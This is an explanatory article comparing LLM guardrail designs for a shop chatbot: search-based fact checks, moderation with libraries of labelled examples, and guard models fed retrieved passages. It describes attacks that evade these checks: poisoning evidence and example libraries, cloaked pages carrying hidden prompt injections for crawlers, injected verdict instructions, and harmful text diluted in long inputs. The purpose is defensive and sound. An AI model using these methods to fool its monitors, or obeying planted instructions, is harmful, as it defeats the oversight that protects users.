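Badshah and colleagues compared the models' verdicts with those of human judges using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. When GPT-4o mini judged its own answers to questions that require combining several facts, its kappa was 0.38 without search and 0.70 with it. Without search, the models accepted too many wrong answers, sometimes even when they could answer the question correctly themselves. Having a model check answers from memory is therefore a weak guardrail, even on subjects it knows.

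### Searching the company's own documents

The hallucination check in OpenAI's guardrails package also searches for evidence before the user sees the reply, but it searches the operator's own files. According to OpenAI's *Hallucination Detection*, the operator uploads reference documents to a vector store. OpenAI's *Retrieval* describes this as an index that finds passages close in meaning to a query, even when they share few or no words with it. A model then compares the factual claims in the reply with the passages. The guardrail blocks the reply if the model finds a contradicted or unsupported claim and its confidence reaches a threshold set by the operator. OpenAI suggests starting at 0.7.

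This check runs a new search, unlike the fact check in NeMo Guardrails, so it may find the right page of the returns policy when the main model answered from the wrong one. The company also decides who can add documents, which it can't do on the web.

A private store can't confirm the kettle recall unless someone has uploaded the notice. OpenAI's check flags claims that the documents don't support, so it could block the true statement that the maker recalled the K20 in March. The check suits questions that the company's documents should answer, such as how long customers have to return a product.

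OpenAI tested the check on 300 statements about Microsoft, Oracle and Ford, using 15 of the companies' financial filings as the reference documents. Half of the statements were false or unsupported. With the default model, GPT-4.1 mini, and a threshold that caught 95% of these, 79% of the flagged statements were in fact false or unsupported. The check also flagged about a quarter of the acceptable statements. At these rates, if 50 out of 1,000 replies were wrong, as in the earlier calculation for AlignScore, about 16% of the blocks would be correct.

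The check is also slow. The default model took a median of 7 seconds, far longer than AlignScore, which doesn't search, and 5% of its checks took more than 43 seconds. GPT-5 mini was the best of the four models overall at telling false statements from acceptable ones, but it took a median of 23 seconds, and with the threshold set to catch 95% of the false statements, it was no more precise than the default. GPT-5 took a median of 34 seconds, and 5% of its checks took nearly nine minutes or longer. Newer models may well do better, but a shop should measure the slowest checks as well as the typical ones before using one.

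Adding more documents made the default model less accurate. OpenAI reports a ROC AUC of 0.91 with a 1-megabyte document store and 0.80 with a 105-megabyte store, most of which was unrelated financial material. ROC AUC is the chance that the check scores a randomly chosen false statement higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one. The search returned passages that were similar to the claim but not useful for checking it. A shop would probably get better results from a small document store with its current returns policy than from one with all its documents.

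OpenAI recommends turning off the written reasoning in live use, which cuts the median delay by 40% on average. The guardrail then returns only a verdict and a confidence score, so the shop's staff can't see which statements failed the check. One compromise is to rerun the check with reasoning turned on for a sample of blocked replies.

The check also fails open if the model returns its verdict in the wrong format. The guardrail then treats the reply as acceptable and records an error message. The shop should record these cases separately, as with the token limit in NeMo Guardrails.

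### Comparing an answer with supplied sources

Cloud providers sell a simpler check. The grounding services in Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft's Azure determine whether supplied source text supports an answer. They don't look for evidence themselves, so they miss errors in the source text, as does the fact check in NeMo Guardrails.

A service that doesn't search is easier to test than one that does. The shop can label a set of replies and passages once and know that any error comes from the comparison, not from a change in search results. The shop can also use such a service as the last step of a search-based check, after its own code has collected the evidence.

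Independent measurements are scarce. Guardrails AI's *AI Guardrails Index* scores Microsoft's service at 0.65 and Guardrails AI's own model at 0.77. Blue Guardrails' *Hallucination Detection Comparison* tests the Azure and Bedrock services alongside the company's own product. Both companies sell competing checks, so their rankings are weak evidence. Blue Guardrails also reports that 24% to 65% of model responses in its pharmaceutical test contained unsupported or false information, even though the models had source documents. If that is roughly right, a model's answers still need to be checked against its sources, even when those sources are good.

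### Missing and misread evidence

A search-based checker can go wrong because it never finds the right evidence. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) measures the effect of this by comparing a checker's accuracy when it searches with its accuracy when it is given the correct evidence. On 63 real-world claims from AVeriTeC, a collection of claims investigated by professional fact-checkers, accuracy was 38% after one search, 48% when the model could request a second search, and 87% with the correct evidence. On 55 claims about climate, allowing a second search lowered accuracy from 60% to 56%, while the correct evidence raised it to 71%. The samples are small, and the gain from a second search on AVeriTeC amounts to six claims, but the gain from having the correct evidence is much larger.

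Searching more, the obvious remedy, has produced disappointing results. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) checked 293 claims twice with the same small model. The model first searched small collections that contained little besides the relevant evidence, then about 20 million Wikipedia passages or large archives of web pages. Accuracy after a single search was 17 to 29 points lower with the large collections.

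Pavlíček and colleagues also tested more elaborate procedures, in which the model planned questions, asked follow-ups or chose its own search tools. None recovered the loss. With the small collections, these procedures used two to nine times as many model calls without a consistent gain. A larger model might plan its searches better, but the shop shouldn't assume that extra searches will improve results enough to justify the added model calls.

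*Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) notes that checkers tend to reject a claim when a shallow search finds no support, but that further searching can bring in noise and conflicting material. To decide when to stop, its method uses a separate small model to score whether the evidence is sufficient. The search ends once the score reaches 0.8, or after four rounds.

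Using better sources seems more promising than running more searches. BAFE beat SAFE with at most one Google search per claim, and Zhao and colleagues attribute this result to BAFE starting from fuller pages. For product recalls, the shop could search the safety regulator's site first and search the wider web only if it finds nothing there.

A system can reach the wrong verdict even with complete evidence. With the small collections, the system in Pavlíček and colleagues' test wrongly answered "not enough information" for 34 claims, and in 33 of these cases the model had all the evidence it needed. The model gave no definite verdict in 15 of those 33 cases, and in the other 18 it gave one that the system's validation rules overturned.

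One of the claims was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring what workers have contributed to the country's prosperity. The search found a sentence stating that the holiday honours those contributions. The model's reasoning correctly treated this as refuting the claim, but the model wrote "supported" in the verdict field. A validation rule found no supporting passage and changed the verdict to "not enough information". Another search couldn't have helped, because the first had already found the evidence that refuted the claim.

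Xie and colleagues found a similar mixture when they examined 135 of FIRE's errors by hand. Missing or inaccurate outside evidence explained 30 of them, and faulty reasoning explained 26. In one reasoning error, the model rejected a claim about "FUN Word-Cross Puzzle" because the name in the evidence was "Word-Cross Puzzle". Another 44 errors came from the test data, which included mislabelled claims and entries that weren't claims, so published accuracy figures for these checkers are somewhat unreliable.

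The practical defence is to store the evidence with each verdict, so that staff can tell a failed search from misread evidence. Treating claims that the evidence contradicts differently from claims for which no evidence was found would also help, but current systems are poor at identifying the latter. Pavlíček and colleagues report that no system in the second AVeriTeC competition scored above 0.1 on claims with insufficient or conflicting evidence.

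### Pages planted to mislead the checker

Someone may also publish false evidence deliberately. *Fact2Fiction* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied poisoning attacks on two fact-checkers that break a claim into smaller questions and search for evidence on each. The researchers added misleading texts to the stored web pages that the checkers searched. When they added one misleading text for every 100 pieces of genuine evidence, the checkers reversed more than 40% of the verdicts they had previously got right.

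In the experiment, the texts went straight into the collection. On the live web, a real attacker would first need a search engine to index the planted pages and rank them highly. The shop's kettle question might still be an easy target, since few pages discuss a particular kettle and a dishonest seller could publish several.

He and colleagues tested three defences against the 1% attack:

- Rewording the claim before checking it reduced the share of reversed verdicts only slightly, to 39% for both checkers.
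- Filtering out groups of suspiciously similar texts reduced it to about 26%. But the checkers still gave some wrong verdict, including "not enough evidence", on 47% of the claims.
- Looking for unnatural wording offered little protection, because the planted texts read much like genuine ones.

Breaking a claim into smaller questions also gives some protection. An older attack, which was less tailored and used more planted text, reversed 57% of verdicts from a checker that searched only for the whole claim, compared with 42% and 45% for the two checkers that asked smaller questions.

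The explanations that fact-checkers publish with their verdicts make this kind of attack more effective, because they reveal which evidence mattered. He and colleagues found that when few texts were planted, using the explanations raised the share of reversed verdicts by up to 12 percentage points. A shop can keep the full explanation in its internal records for staff to inspect and give customers only a short reason. This should remove some of the attacker's advantage, though attackers can still learn something from the verdicts alone.

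Restricting the sources is a more basic defence. *FactAlign* (2024) describes a checker, modelled partly on SAFE, that searches Wikipedia instead of the open web to save money and control the search. But this reduces coverage. In Zhao and colleagues' test, a method that relied on a single Wikipedia page agreed with the annotators on only 70% of facts, mainly because the page often lacked the information. Wikipedia is also open to public editing, so anyone choosing trusted sites should consider who can edit them. The same applies to a stored library of moderation examples.

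### Pages that show a crawler something else

A website can recognise a visiting program and send it different content from what people see. In March 2025, the security company Tenable reported in *OpenAI SearchGPT Results Tampering with Prompt Injection* that this worked against SearchGPT, OpenAI's search assistant. Tenable's test site showed people ordinary content but sent a page with hidden instructions to OpenAI's crawler, the program that collects web pages for the assistant. OpenAI had not deployed a fix when Tenable published the report.

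SearchGPT answers questions and doesn't check claims for a guardrail, but a guardrail that fetches web pages could have the same weakness. That weakness would also undermine the main advantage of grounding. If one of the shop's staff opened the cited page to see why the guardrail approved a reply, the page would look harmless and might even contain different text.

The guardrail should therefore store the exact text that the judging model read, not just the page's address. It could also fetch important pages again with a request that the site can't tell from an ordinary visit, and reject them if the two versions differ in substance. For a recall, it could require a second, independent source. These precautions are sensible but untested. Comparing versions will also produce false alarms, because many legitimate sites vary their content by country or visitor.

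SAFE and several of its successors read only the short snippets that a search company returns, so they never send their own crawler to the site. This reduces the risk that a site will treat the checker differently from other visitors, but the site can still treat the search company's crawler differently. Snippets also leave out context that the checker may need.

### Instructions addressed to the judging model

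Planted text may also include an instruction to return a particular verdict, which is a prompt injection aimed at the guardrail itself. In experiments by He and colleagues, a small amount of planted text with a simple instruction of this kind reversed 19% and 16% of verdicts in the two checkers that generate smaller questions. Text that only repeated a false claim, or repeated that a true claim was false, reversed 18% and 15%, so the instruction added almost nothing.

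The checker that searched only for the whole claim was more vulnerable. The instruction reversed 35% of its verdicts, while simple repetition reversed 24%. Breaking up the claim therefore seems to help against injected instructions as well. But He and colleagues used one fixed wording and GPT-4o mini, and a more sophisticated injection could reverse more verdicts.

The design of the guardrail can also limit the damage from an injection. If the judging model has no tools and can return only "supported", "contradicted" or "not found", a successful injection can change the verdict but can't make the model send an email or issue a refund. A checker that writes its own follow-up searches needs an extra control, since an injected instruction could influence the next query. Pavlíček and colleagues tested a procedure that screens each proposed query for embedded instructions before running it.

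Their system also rejects a "supported" or "refuted" verdict unless the model has marked at least one passage as supporting that verdict, with a confidence of 0.6 or more. This rule could stop an injection that changes only the verdict, but not one that also changes the model's assessment of the passages. On AVeriTeC claims with no attacker involved, the full set of validation rules lowered accuracy by six points, to 65%.

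## Moderation with a database of labelled examples

A web search can't settle whether "I could murder whoever packed this kettle" is a threat, because that depends on what the shop counts as one. *Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen et al., 2024) describes a moderation system from Meta that looks up similar labelled examples before giving each verdict.

### How Class-RAG finds and uses examples

Class-RAG first turns the new text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. An embedding model learns to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings, so a program can measure how alike two texts are. For embeddings *a* and *b*,

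distance = √((*a*₁ − *b*₁)² + (*a*₂ − *b*₂)² + …).

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the kettle complaint has the embedding (0.8, 0.3). Its nearer neighbour is "I'd like to strangle your courier", at (0.7, 0.3), which is 0.1 away. "Where is my parcel?", at (0.2, 0.9), is about 0.85 away.

The library holds 3,484 safe and 3,566 unsafe examples. Each entry has a text, a label, an embedding and a short explanation of the label, which a larger language model wrote. The texts are mostly descriptions of scenes, like the prompts people type into image generators. Chen and colleagues started with about 61,000 of these, grouped similar ones and kept the most central text from each group.

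For each new text, a search program fetches the two nearest safe examples and the two nearest unsafe ones. Chen and colleagues trained a classifier from the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 that takes the text and the four examples and gives a probability that the text is unsafe. The classifier has to compare which examples the new text resembles more, because there are always two of each kind and counting labels would always give a tie.

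One prompt in the training data reads, "The surgeon's steady hand guides the scalpel, a precision instrument, through delicate tissue." The search returns these four examples, paraphrased here:

| Retrieved example | Label | Stored explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A surgeon's steady hand guides a scalpel in delicate surgery | Unsafe | Could trigger or glorify self-harm |
| A surgeon's steady hand wields a cutter in a complex procedure | Unsafe | Could seem to glorify violence |
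| A surgeon's confident hand moves a scalpel in precise surgery | Safe | Neutral account of a medical procedure |
| A surgeon's confident grip holds scissors before an incision | Safe | Neutral account of a medical procedure |

The training answer is "unsafe" and cites the first example. Most people would probably call the prompt harmless, and the stored labels look inconsistent, since little except the words "steady" and "confident" separates the safe examples from the unsafe ones. But a moderator can easily see this inconsistency in the stored examples, whereas it would be much harder to find in a model's training.

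The classifier learned in training to give its label before its reasoning. In live use, it stops after the label to save time, so staff can see which examples it read but not how it weighed them.

### How much retrieval helps

Chen and colleagues compared Class-RAG with two classifiers that don't use retrieval. One is a small moderation model from Meta, and the other is the same Llama 3 model trained with a list of forbidden categories instead of examples. The scores below are areas under the precision-recall curve, which summarise precision and recall over all thresholds. A perfect classifier scores 1.

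| Test set | Small model | Llama 3 without retrieval | Class-RAG | Class-RAG with 1,691 added examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoPro | 0.981 | 1.000 | 1.000 | Not tested |
| CoPro, average including altered text | 0.840 | 0.908 | 0.938 | Not tested |
| I2P++ | 0.361 | 0.165 | 0.229 | 0.791 |
| I2P++, average including altered text | 0.221 | 0.141 | 0.235 | 0.677 |
| Unsafe Diffusion | 0.949 | 0.867 | 0.917 | 0.985 |
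| Unsafe Diffusion, average including altered text | 0.880 | 0.803 | 0.914 | 0.974 |

The training prompts came from CoPro. Llama 3 scored 1.000 on CoPro's unaltered test prompts without retrieval, so the test was too easy to show any benefit. Chen and colleagues then altered the prompts in eight ways, such as adding typing errors, splitting words or replacing letters with similar-looking characters. Retrieval helped most with the similar-looking characters, raising the score from 0.697 to 0.805. On a second CoPro test set, less like the training data, retrieval raised the average score, including altered prompts, only from 0.915 to 0.920. With a different embedding model, the average fell to 0.901, so a poor choice of embedding model can cancel the benefit.

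The most striking result is on I2P++, where adding examples to the library raised the score from 0.229 to 0.791 without retraining. This gain probably overstates what a shop could expect. The added examples differed from the test prompts but came from the same two collections, and the classifiers without retrieval had no chance to learn from them. I2P++ also takes its unsafe prompts from one source and its safe ones from photo captions, so a search for similar texts may have partly separated the prompts by writing style, which wouldn't help with real customers.

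With altered text included, the first 212 examples added to the library raised the I2P++ score from 0.235 to 0.501, about 60% of the total gain. Doubling the additions to 425 raised it to 0.554, and adding all 1,691 raised it to 0.677. Giving the classifier more examples per prompt also helped, but the gains levelled off at around eight, and each extra example makes the classifier's input longer.

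Badly matched examples can be worse than none. Class-RAG averaged 0.303 on I2P++ with no examples and 0.235 with four from its original library. Even harmless documents can change a guard model's verdict, and here the examples seem to have made the verdicts worse. A shop's moderators should therefore build a library from the shop's own messages instead of borrowing one from an image generator.

Altered text can also make the search return irrelevant examples. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a prompt about a clock tower had stray spaces inside its words, and the search returned two texts about old men, one about a festival dancer, and one about a giggling child. On I2P++, inserting punctuation reduced the score from 0.791 to 0.318, even with the larger library. Cleaning up spacing and unusual characters before computing the embedding should prevent some of these failures.

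Other researchers have had mixed results with Class-RAG. *CARO* (Wu, Lu and Mou, 2026) reports an average F1 score of 75.5 for Class-RAG on Chinese moderation data, against 84.2 for the same base model with ordinary training on labelled examples. *CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports slightly higher average recall for Class-RAG than for ordinary training (78.6% against 76.6%) on posts from the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu. Both groups were promoting their own methods and may not have tuned Class-RAG as carefully as its designers would. Even so, their results suggest that better accuracy is not the main reason to keep a library.

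### Correcting a verdict within minutes

A better reason to use a library of examples is that moderators can correct mistakes quickly. Suppose the shop's guardrail blocks "This kettle is the bomb!" A moderator can add the sentence to the library as a safe example. The system computes its embedding, updates the search index, and can then use the new entry when it classifies similar messages. Chen and colleagues say such a change takes effect within minutes to hours, depending on how quickly the index updates, while retraining typically takes several days to weeks.

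Computing time explains little of this difference, since Chen and colleagues trained their classifier in less than 3.5 hours of GPU time. Most of the delay comes from collecting examples, labelling them and trying new versions of the model. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) describes the same problem for guard models in general, which need new training data whenever the policy changes. Retraining can also change verdicts on unrelated messages, so the shop would have to test everything again. A new library entry affects only messages that have it among their nearest examples.

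But the classifier may not follow the edited library. To test this, Chen and colleagues reversed every label in the library and removed the explanations. The classifier then changed its verdict from safe to unsafe on over 99% of the safe prompts, but from unsafe to safe on only 12% of the unsafe ones. They attribute the difference to Llama 3's safety training, which taught the model to recognise harmful content regardless of the examples.

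That resistance is useful if someone corrupts the library, but it also makes false positives harder to correct. Adding a safe example may not get similar messages through, even though adding an unsafe one should usually get them blocked. The test reversed thousands of labels at once, and most of the unsafe prompts were presumably more harmful than a joke about a kettle, so a single correction could work better or worse than these figures suggest. The moderator should rerun the blocked message after each edit.

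CaseLaw, the system by Lu and colleagues, avoids this problem by leaving out the final classifier. It retrieves the 16 nearest cases from a library of 40,000 and takes a vote among their labels. Each case has its own similarity threshold and counts only if the new post meets it. The post gets the label with the most votes, or goes to a human moderator if no case qualifies.

Lu and colleagues tested this with a policy change for posts about antagonism between men and women. The new policy introduced exceptions and changed the correct label for 20% of the posts. CaseLaw's average recall fell only from 83.9% to 82.8%, while Class-RAG's fell from 78.6% to 66.1%. If the exceptions mainly allowed posts that had previously broken the rules, the drop fits Class-RAG's tendency not to change a verdict from unsafe to safe.

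The experiment also shows that a policy change can require a lot of work. If the change affected a fifth of the library, the same share as of the posts overall, people had to decide on new labels for about 8,000 examples. Relabelling thousands of examples would take the shop longer than the minutes it needs to correct one verdict.

### Retrieving the policy instead of examples

A broad change may be easier to make by editing the policy itself and giving the guard model the relevant passage. *Jev-Guard* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) stores policies in a tree with 73 leaves. The main branches are content moderation, cybersecurity, privacy and legal compliance. Each leaf holds a policy, a task and a list of possible labels.

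To check an action, Jev-Guard's 2-billion-parameter model starts at the top of the tree and reads a description of each branch to pick one, repeating this until it reaches a leaf. It then judges the action under the policy there. The application has to specify the type of check and, for legal compliance, which law or company policy applies, so Jev-Guard doesn't work out which laws are relevant.

In Hu and colleagues' own tests, the system correctly classified 93.72% of 7,033 cases as safe or unsafe, with a median time of 58 milliseconds per case, excluding the search through the tree. A complete review, which also includes a separate decision on whether to permit the action, took 240 milliseconds on average on one graphics processor. A version of the same base model that writes out its verdict was about as accurate, at 93.36%, but took a median of 514 milliseconds without searching the tree.

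Policy retrieval looked weaker in a smaller test of 86 cases with safety labels. The model was right 66% of the time when it retrieved one policy through the tree, and 79% when it received all 73 policies. With one policy, it missed 28 of 50 unsafe cases, including one where it never reached a leaf, compared with 11 when it had all the policies. Retrieving one policy led to fewer false alarms, 1 instead of 7 out of 36 safe cases, and took less than a third of the time. The sample is too small to rule out chance as the reason for the difference in overall accuracy.

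Choosing the wrong policy explains little of this, because supplying the correct leaf directly raised accuracy only to 67%. On the legal compliance cases, the model found the correct policy every time but gave the right safety verdict on 18 of 41. Even if the right policy is recorded in a guardrail log, the model may not have applied it correctly.

Hu and colleagues also edited the policies without retraining the model. Jev-Guard has one output for safe or unsafe and another for a specific label, such as "compliant" or "violation". When they cut the data storage limit from 90 to 30 days, the safety output correctly changed to unsafe on all six affected cases, but the label output still gave "compliant". The safety output also classified six cases of 14-day storage as unsafe, although 14 days was within the limit.

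Moving one leaf of the tree made no difference to which policy the model found, but adding a new level of grouping reduced correct routing from 95% to 86% of cases. When Hu and colleagues split a category in two, the model failed on all four cases that depended on the new distinction. If the shop shortened its returns period from 60 to 30 days, it should test requests made after 20, 45 and 70 days before trusting the edited policy. It should also check what the verdict controls, because in Jev-Guard, editing a leaf's policy changes the safety diagnosis but not the separate decision to allow or block an action.

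### When outsiders can influence the library

In the setups described so far, only the operator's staff edit the examples or policies. But customers and attackers produce new examples every day, and an operator may want to collect them automatically. A shop might add messages that users report, feedback from people who think the guardrail wrongly blocked them, or anything that looks like an attack.

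*Rebuff* (Pienaar and Anver, 2023) is an open-source tool that automatically stores suspected attacks. It checks for prompt injection with simple rules, a language model and a comparison of the input's embedding with those of past attacks. It also adds a secret "canary" word to the main model's instructions. If that word appears in a reply, the user may have tricked the model into revealing its instructions, so Rebuff stores the user's input as an attack and can recognise similar inputs later.

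In the standard setup, this memory depends on OpenAI for the language model and Pinecone for the database, according to Rebuff's documentation. The documentation describes the tool as a prototype, and AppSec Santa reports that its developers archived it in May 2025. Learning from blocked attacks remains attractive because attackers often reuse wording that has worked before.

Storing examples without review can also turn one mistake into many. If a fault in the main model makes the canary word appear, the tool may store an innocent question and then flag others like it. The problem would be much worse in a system that stored every blocked message. At the rates assumed earlier for ShieldGemma, 57% of blocks would be mistakes, so most of the stored "attacks" would be ordinary messages.

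Someone could also cause such mistakes on purpose. If text that resembles common customer questions is stored in the library as an attack, the guardrail may start blocking honest customers. False reports of wrongful blocking could add harmful messages to the library as safe examples. When labels were reversed, Class-RAG readily followed the unsafe labels but resisted the safe ones, which suggests that it is more vulnerable to the first kind of poisoning.

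Class-RAG reads only four examples per message, two safe and two unsafe, so a large library offers limited protection against false entries. Two false entries close to a certain kind of message could supply both of the safe examples or both of the unsafe ones, even if the library held thousands of correct entries elsewhere.

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) added five hostile texts for each targeted question to a database of 2,681,468 genuine texts. The language model then gave the attacker's chosen answer to 97% of the targeted questions, even though the attacker couldn't see the database or query the search system. A later attack, in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), uses only one hostile text per question.

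These experiments tested question answering, not moderation, so the 97% doesn't carry over to a guardrail. A moderation classifier chooses between a few labels and may recognise harmful content from its own training. Class-RAG also supplies a fixed mix of safe and unsafe examples, so the classifier always gets both. But in either system, a hostile text must first be among the few that the search returns, and the number of genuine texts on other subjects barely affects whether it is.

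Zou and colleagues also tried rewording the questions and filtering out texts with unnatural wording. Neither was sufficient, as with pages planted on the web, but the shop can control what enters its own library.

### Controlling what enters the library

The simplest control is to hold reports and suspected attacks in a separate queue, where the guardrail can't retrieve them, until a person has checked the text and label. The reviewer needs the original message as well as its embedding, because the embedding is a list of numbers that a person can't interpret.

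Review also catches ordinary errors, such as an easily spotted one in an entry that Class-RAG retrieved. The entry describes an old man with twinkling eyes telling stories of his youth, but it is labelled "unsafe". Instead of an explanation, it has an error message from the program that should have written one.

For borderline messages, two people can label each entry without seeing each other's answers. Lu and colleagues used this double-blind review for 10% of the labels in each of five rounds, and required relabelling unless agreement exceeded 95%. They also tested each case before adding it to the library, choosing a similarity threshold that balanced catching harmful posts against blocking safe ones. A threshold also limits how many messages one bad entry can affect.

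Reviewers should also check for near-duplicates. Lu and colleagues warn that many almost identical cases can overwhelm a vote, and that a label with too many cases can win just because it is common. A hundred reports of the same message should therefore add at most one entry, which also makes a coordinated reporting campaign less effective.

Each entry should record where the text came from, who chose the label and who approved it. Hu and colleagues keep such a record for their training data, separating labels taken directly from a source, labels converted by a fixed rule, and labels guessed from keywords. They give the guessed labels a quarter of the usual weight in training and never use them to measure accuracy. A shop could likewise keep unconfirmed customer reports out of its tests.

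Review takes time, which weakens the main advantage of a library. If a harmful message is spreading and the shop doesn't want to wait for two reviewers, it could let a few trusted employees add an urgent entry that expires after a day unless someone else approves it. Because entries labelled unsafe can easily block too much, the employee should first test the new entry on a sample of recent harmless messages.

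The shop should also save a new version of the library with every change, and log which version and which examples were given to the guard model for each verdict. If complaints suddenly rise on Tuesday afternoon, staff can rerun the same messages with Monday's version to see whether an edit is responsible. If it is, they can restore the earlier version.

A full rollback also removes every good correction made since Monday. With provenance records, the shop can remove only the entries from the suspect source. It should then recheck the messages that the guardrail judged with those entries and clear any cached verdicts. Otherwise, the same mistake may keep affecting customers after the entries are removed.

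## How retrieved documents change a guard model's verdict

Staff choose Class-RAG's examples to help its classifier, but a guard model may also read documents that the system retrieved for the main model, because the application has already combined them with the customer's question. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson et al., 2025) found that these documents can change a guard model's verdict even when they are harmless and nobody has tampered with them.

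### The same request with and without passages

Suppose a customer writes to a shop's system, "Write me a message that will frighten the courier into quitting." A guard model should label this request unsafe. If the system searches for background first, the guard model may receive five passages about delivery companies, followed by the same request. The request is just as harmful, so the verdict should stay the same.

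She et al. ran this comparison on 6,795 harmful queries from seven public test sets. For each query, they searched about 28 million passages from English Wikipedia with BM25, which ranks texts by the words they share with the query. They then put the query and the top five passages into an ordinary RAG template. Each passage had at least 1,000 characters, so the five came to roughly 800 words or more.

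The study tested five guard models: Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4, and two sizes of GPT-oss, a general OpenAI model prompted to act as a guard.

For the output checks, eight language models generated 54,179 responses to the queries, given the passages as context. Each guard model judged each response twice, once with only the original query and once with the query and passages. The response was identical both times, so any change in verdict had to come from the passages.

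The flip rate is the share of cases in which the verdict changes when documents are added. A flip can correct a mistake or introduce a new one. If *F* is the flip rate and *p* is the share of flips that are new errors, then

rise in the error rate = *F·p* − *F*·(1 − *p*) = *F*·(2*p* − 1).

If half the flips are new errors, accuracy doesn't change at all, however high the flip rate.

| | Input checks | Output checks |
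|---|---|---|
| Average flip rate | 10.9% | 8.4% |
| Range across the five guard models | 3% to 24% | 5% to 15% |
| Share of flips that were new errors | 72% | 64% |
| Basis for that share | Every query was harmful | 150 flips labelled by hand |

The input figures are not quite consistent. If 10.9% of verdicts flip and 72% of those flips are new errors, the share of missed harmful queries should rise by 4.8 percentage points, but She and colleagues report an average rise of 7.3 points. A rise that large would require about 83% of all flips to be new errors. The 72% is probably an average of the five models' own shares, which counts each model equally regardless of how often its verdicts flip.

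Llama Guard 4 was the least stable input check, changing its verdict on 24% of the 6,795 queries. If 90% of those changes were new errors, it would have about 1,470 new misses and 160 corrections, and its error rate would rise by about 19 percentage points. This is compatible with the reported average, since the other four models would then have an average rise of about 4 points.

The output responses had no labels, so She and colleagues inspected 30 changed verdicts for each guard model, a sample that gives only rough percentages. For Llama Guard 4, 80% of the changes were new errors. For Llama Guard 3, only 33% were, and the passages more often corrected a wrong verdict. Taking the averages at face value, the passages caused about two extra wrong verdicts per 100 responses.

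A model's stability as an input check is also a poor predictor of its stability as an output check. Llama Guard 4 flipped its verdict more often than the other two Llama Guards on inputs and less often than either on outputs. The smaller GPT-oss model was the second most stable on inputs and the least stable on outputs. The flip rate for outputs also depended on which language model had written the response. Developers should therefore test a guard model on the same check they will use it for, with responses from their own chatbot.

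### One passage is enough

Fetching fewer documents helps only a little. She et al. varied the number from one to ten and found that a single document already caused most of the verdict flips. When the smaller GPT-oss model checked outputs, its flip rate was 12.4% with one document and 15.5% with eight. The other models' flip rates on outputs rose by 0.7 to 1.5 percentage points as the number of documents increased.

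Replacing the relevant passages with random ones reduced the output flip rate by 1.4 to 2.6 points for every model except the larger GPT-oss. On input checks, random passages made Llama Guard 2 and 4 less stable and the other three models more stable. Better search results therefore won't necessarily make a guard model more reliable, and passages close to the subject of a request may disrupt its verdicts more than unrelated ones.

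She and colleagues also tried Contriever, which searches by meaning instead of shared words. It lowered the flip rate for most of the guard models, but many flips remained, and the models ranked in roughly the same order. The share of flips that were new errors rose for some models and fell for others.

On 1,569 harmless queries, the input checks also changed their verdicts in about 14% of cases. The queries came from two test sets designed to provoke mistaken blocks, so they resembled "How do I kill the limescale in my kettle?" The rate could be much lower on ordinary customer messages such as "Where is my parcel?"

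Llama Guard 4 had the fewest flips on these harmless queries but the most on harmful ones. This would make sense if added text mainly pushes the model toward "safe", since it can't flip to "safe" on a query it already passes. The two GPT-oss models missed the fewest harmful queries but blocked the most harmless ones.

### Asking the guard model to ignore the passages

She and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, letting the GPT-oss models reason for longer, lowered the larger model's flip rate by about 0.5 points on inputs and 1.5 points on outputs, but took considerably more time and computing. The smaller model ran out of tokens before reaching a verdict in about 20% of cases, so they left it out of the comparison. The fact check in NeMo Guardrails can fail in the same way.

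Rewriting the prompts to tell the guard models to ignore any retrieved passages lowered the flip rate for three of the five models on inputs and for all five on outputs, but many verdicts still flipped.

Prompt layout may explain part of the problem. Under the original input prompt, the guard model had to judge the last user message, which contained both the passages and the query. The rewritten prompt still put both in one field, so the guard model had to work out where the passages ended. An application has access to the customer's exact words, so it could give the guard model only those words, or at least put them in a separate field.

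For an input check, the easiest solution is to judge the customer's message before fetching any documents. A check inside a gateway such as LiteLLM runs after the application has assembled the whole request, so the application would have to send the customer's message separately.

### Harmful text gets diluted

In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) studied the same weakness in much longer texts. They placed harmful and harmless samples among Wikipedia passages that several guard models had all judged safe, and increased the total length from 256 to 32,768 words. They tested 15 guardrails, counting the strict and loose settings of the same model separately. Between the shortest and longest texts, the share of harmful samples caught fell by an average of 50 percentage points, while the share of harmless samples passed fell by only about 1 point.

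The table gives the share of harmful samples that five of these guardrails caught.

| Guard model | 256 words | 1,024 words | 4,096 words | 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 66% | 38% | 26% | 15% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 56% | 25% | 9% | 7% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen, strict | 88% | 85% | 80% | 33% |
| PolyGuard | 92% | 89% | 87% | 50% |
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard | 84% | 82% | 81% | 69% |

The prompts in the experiment by She and colleagues were probably closest in length to the 1,024-word texts. The choice of guard model matters a great deal at that length, because Llama Guard 4 already caught less than half as many harmful samples as it did at 256 words, while three of the other models caught about as many as before.

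To separate the effect of length from that of the harmless text, Chen, Wu and Hu also filled the space with copies of the harmful sample. The share caught fell from 85% to 68% with these copies and from 76% to 25% with harmless filler, so most of the loss comes from dilution by harmless text. In six of the models, attention (the weight a model gives to each part of its input) to the harmful sample was three to five times lower in the longest texts than in the shortest.

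Another of their experiments supports giving the guard model only the text it has to judge. These six models flagged 70% of the cases when given only the harmful sample, up from 48% with the full text. They flagged 24% when given an equal amount of random filler, so the improvement didn't come from shortening the input.

The harmful part of a long document could be anywhere in it. Chen, Wu and Hu suggest splitting the text into chunks of 64 to 512 words and blocking the whole text if the guard model finds any chunk unsafe. Their version picks the chunk size by text length and skips chunking where it didn't help in development. Across five tests, it raised the average score of six guard models by about 22 points, though Qwen3Guard gained under 2 points and PolyGuard didn't improve.

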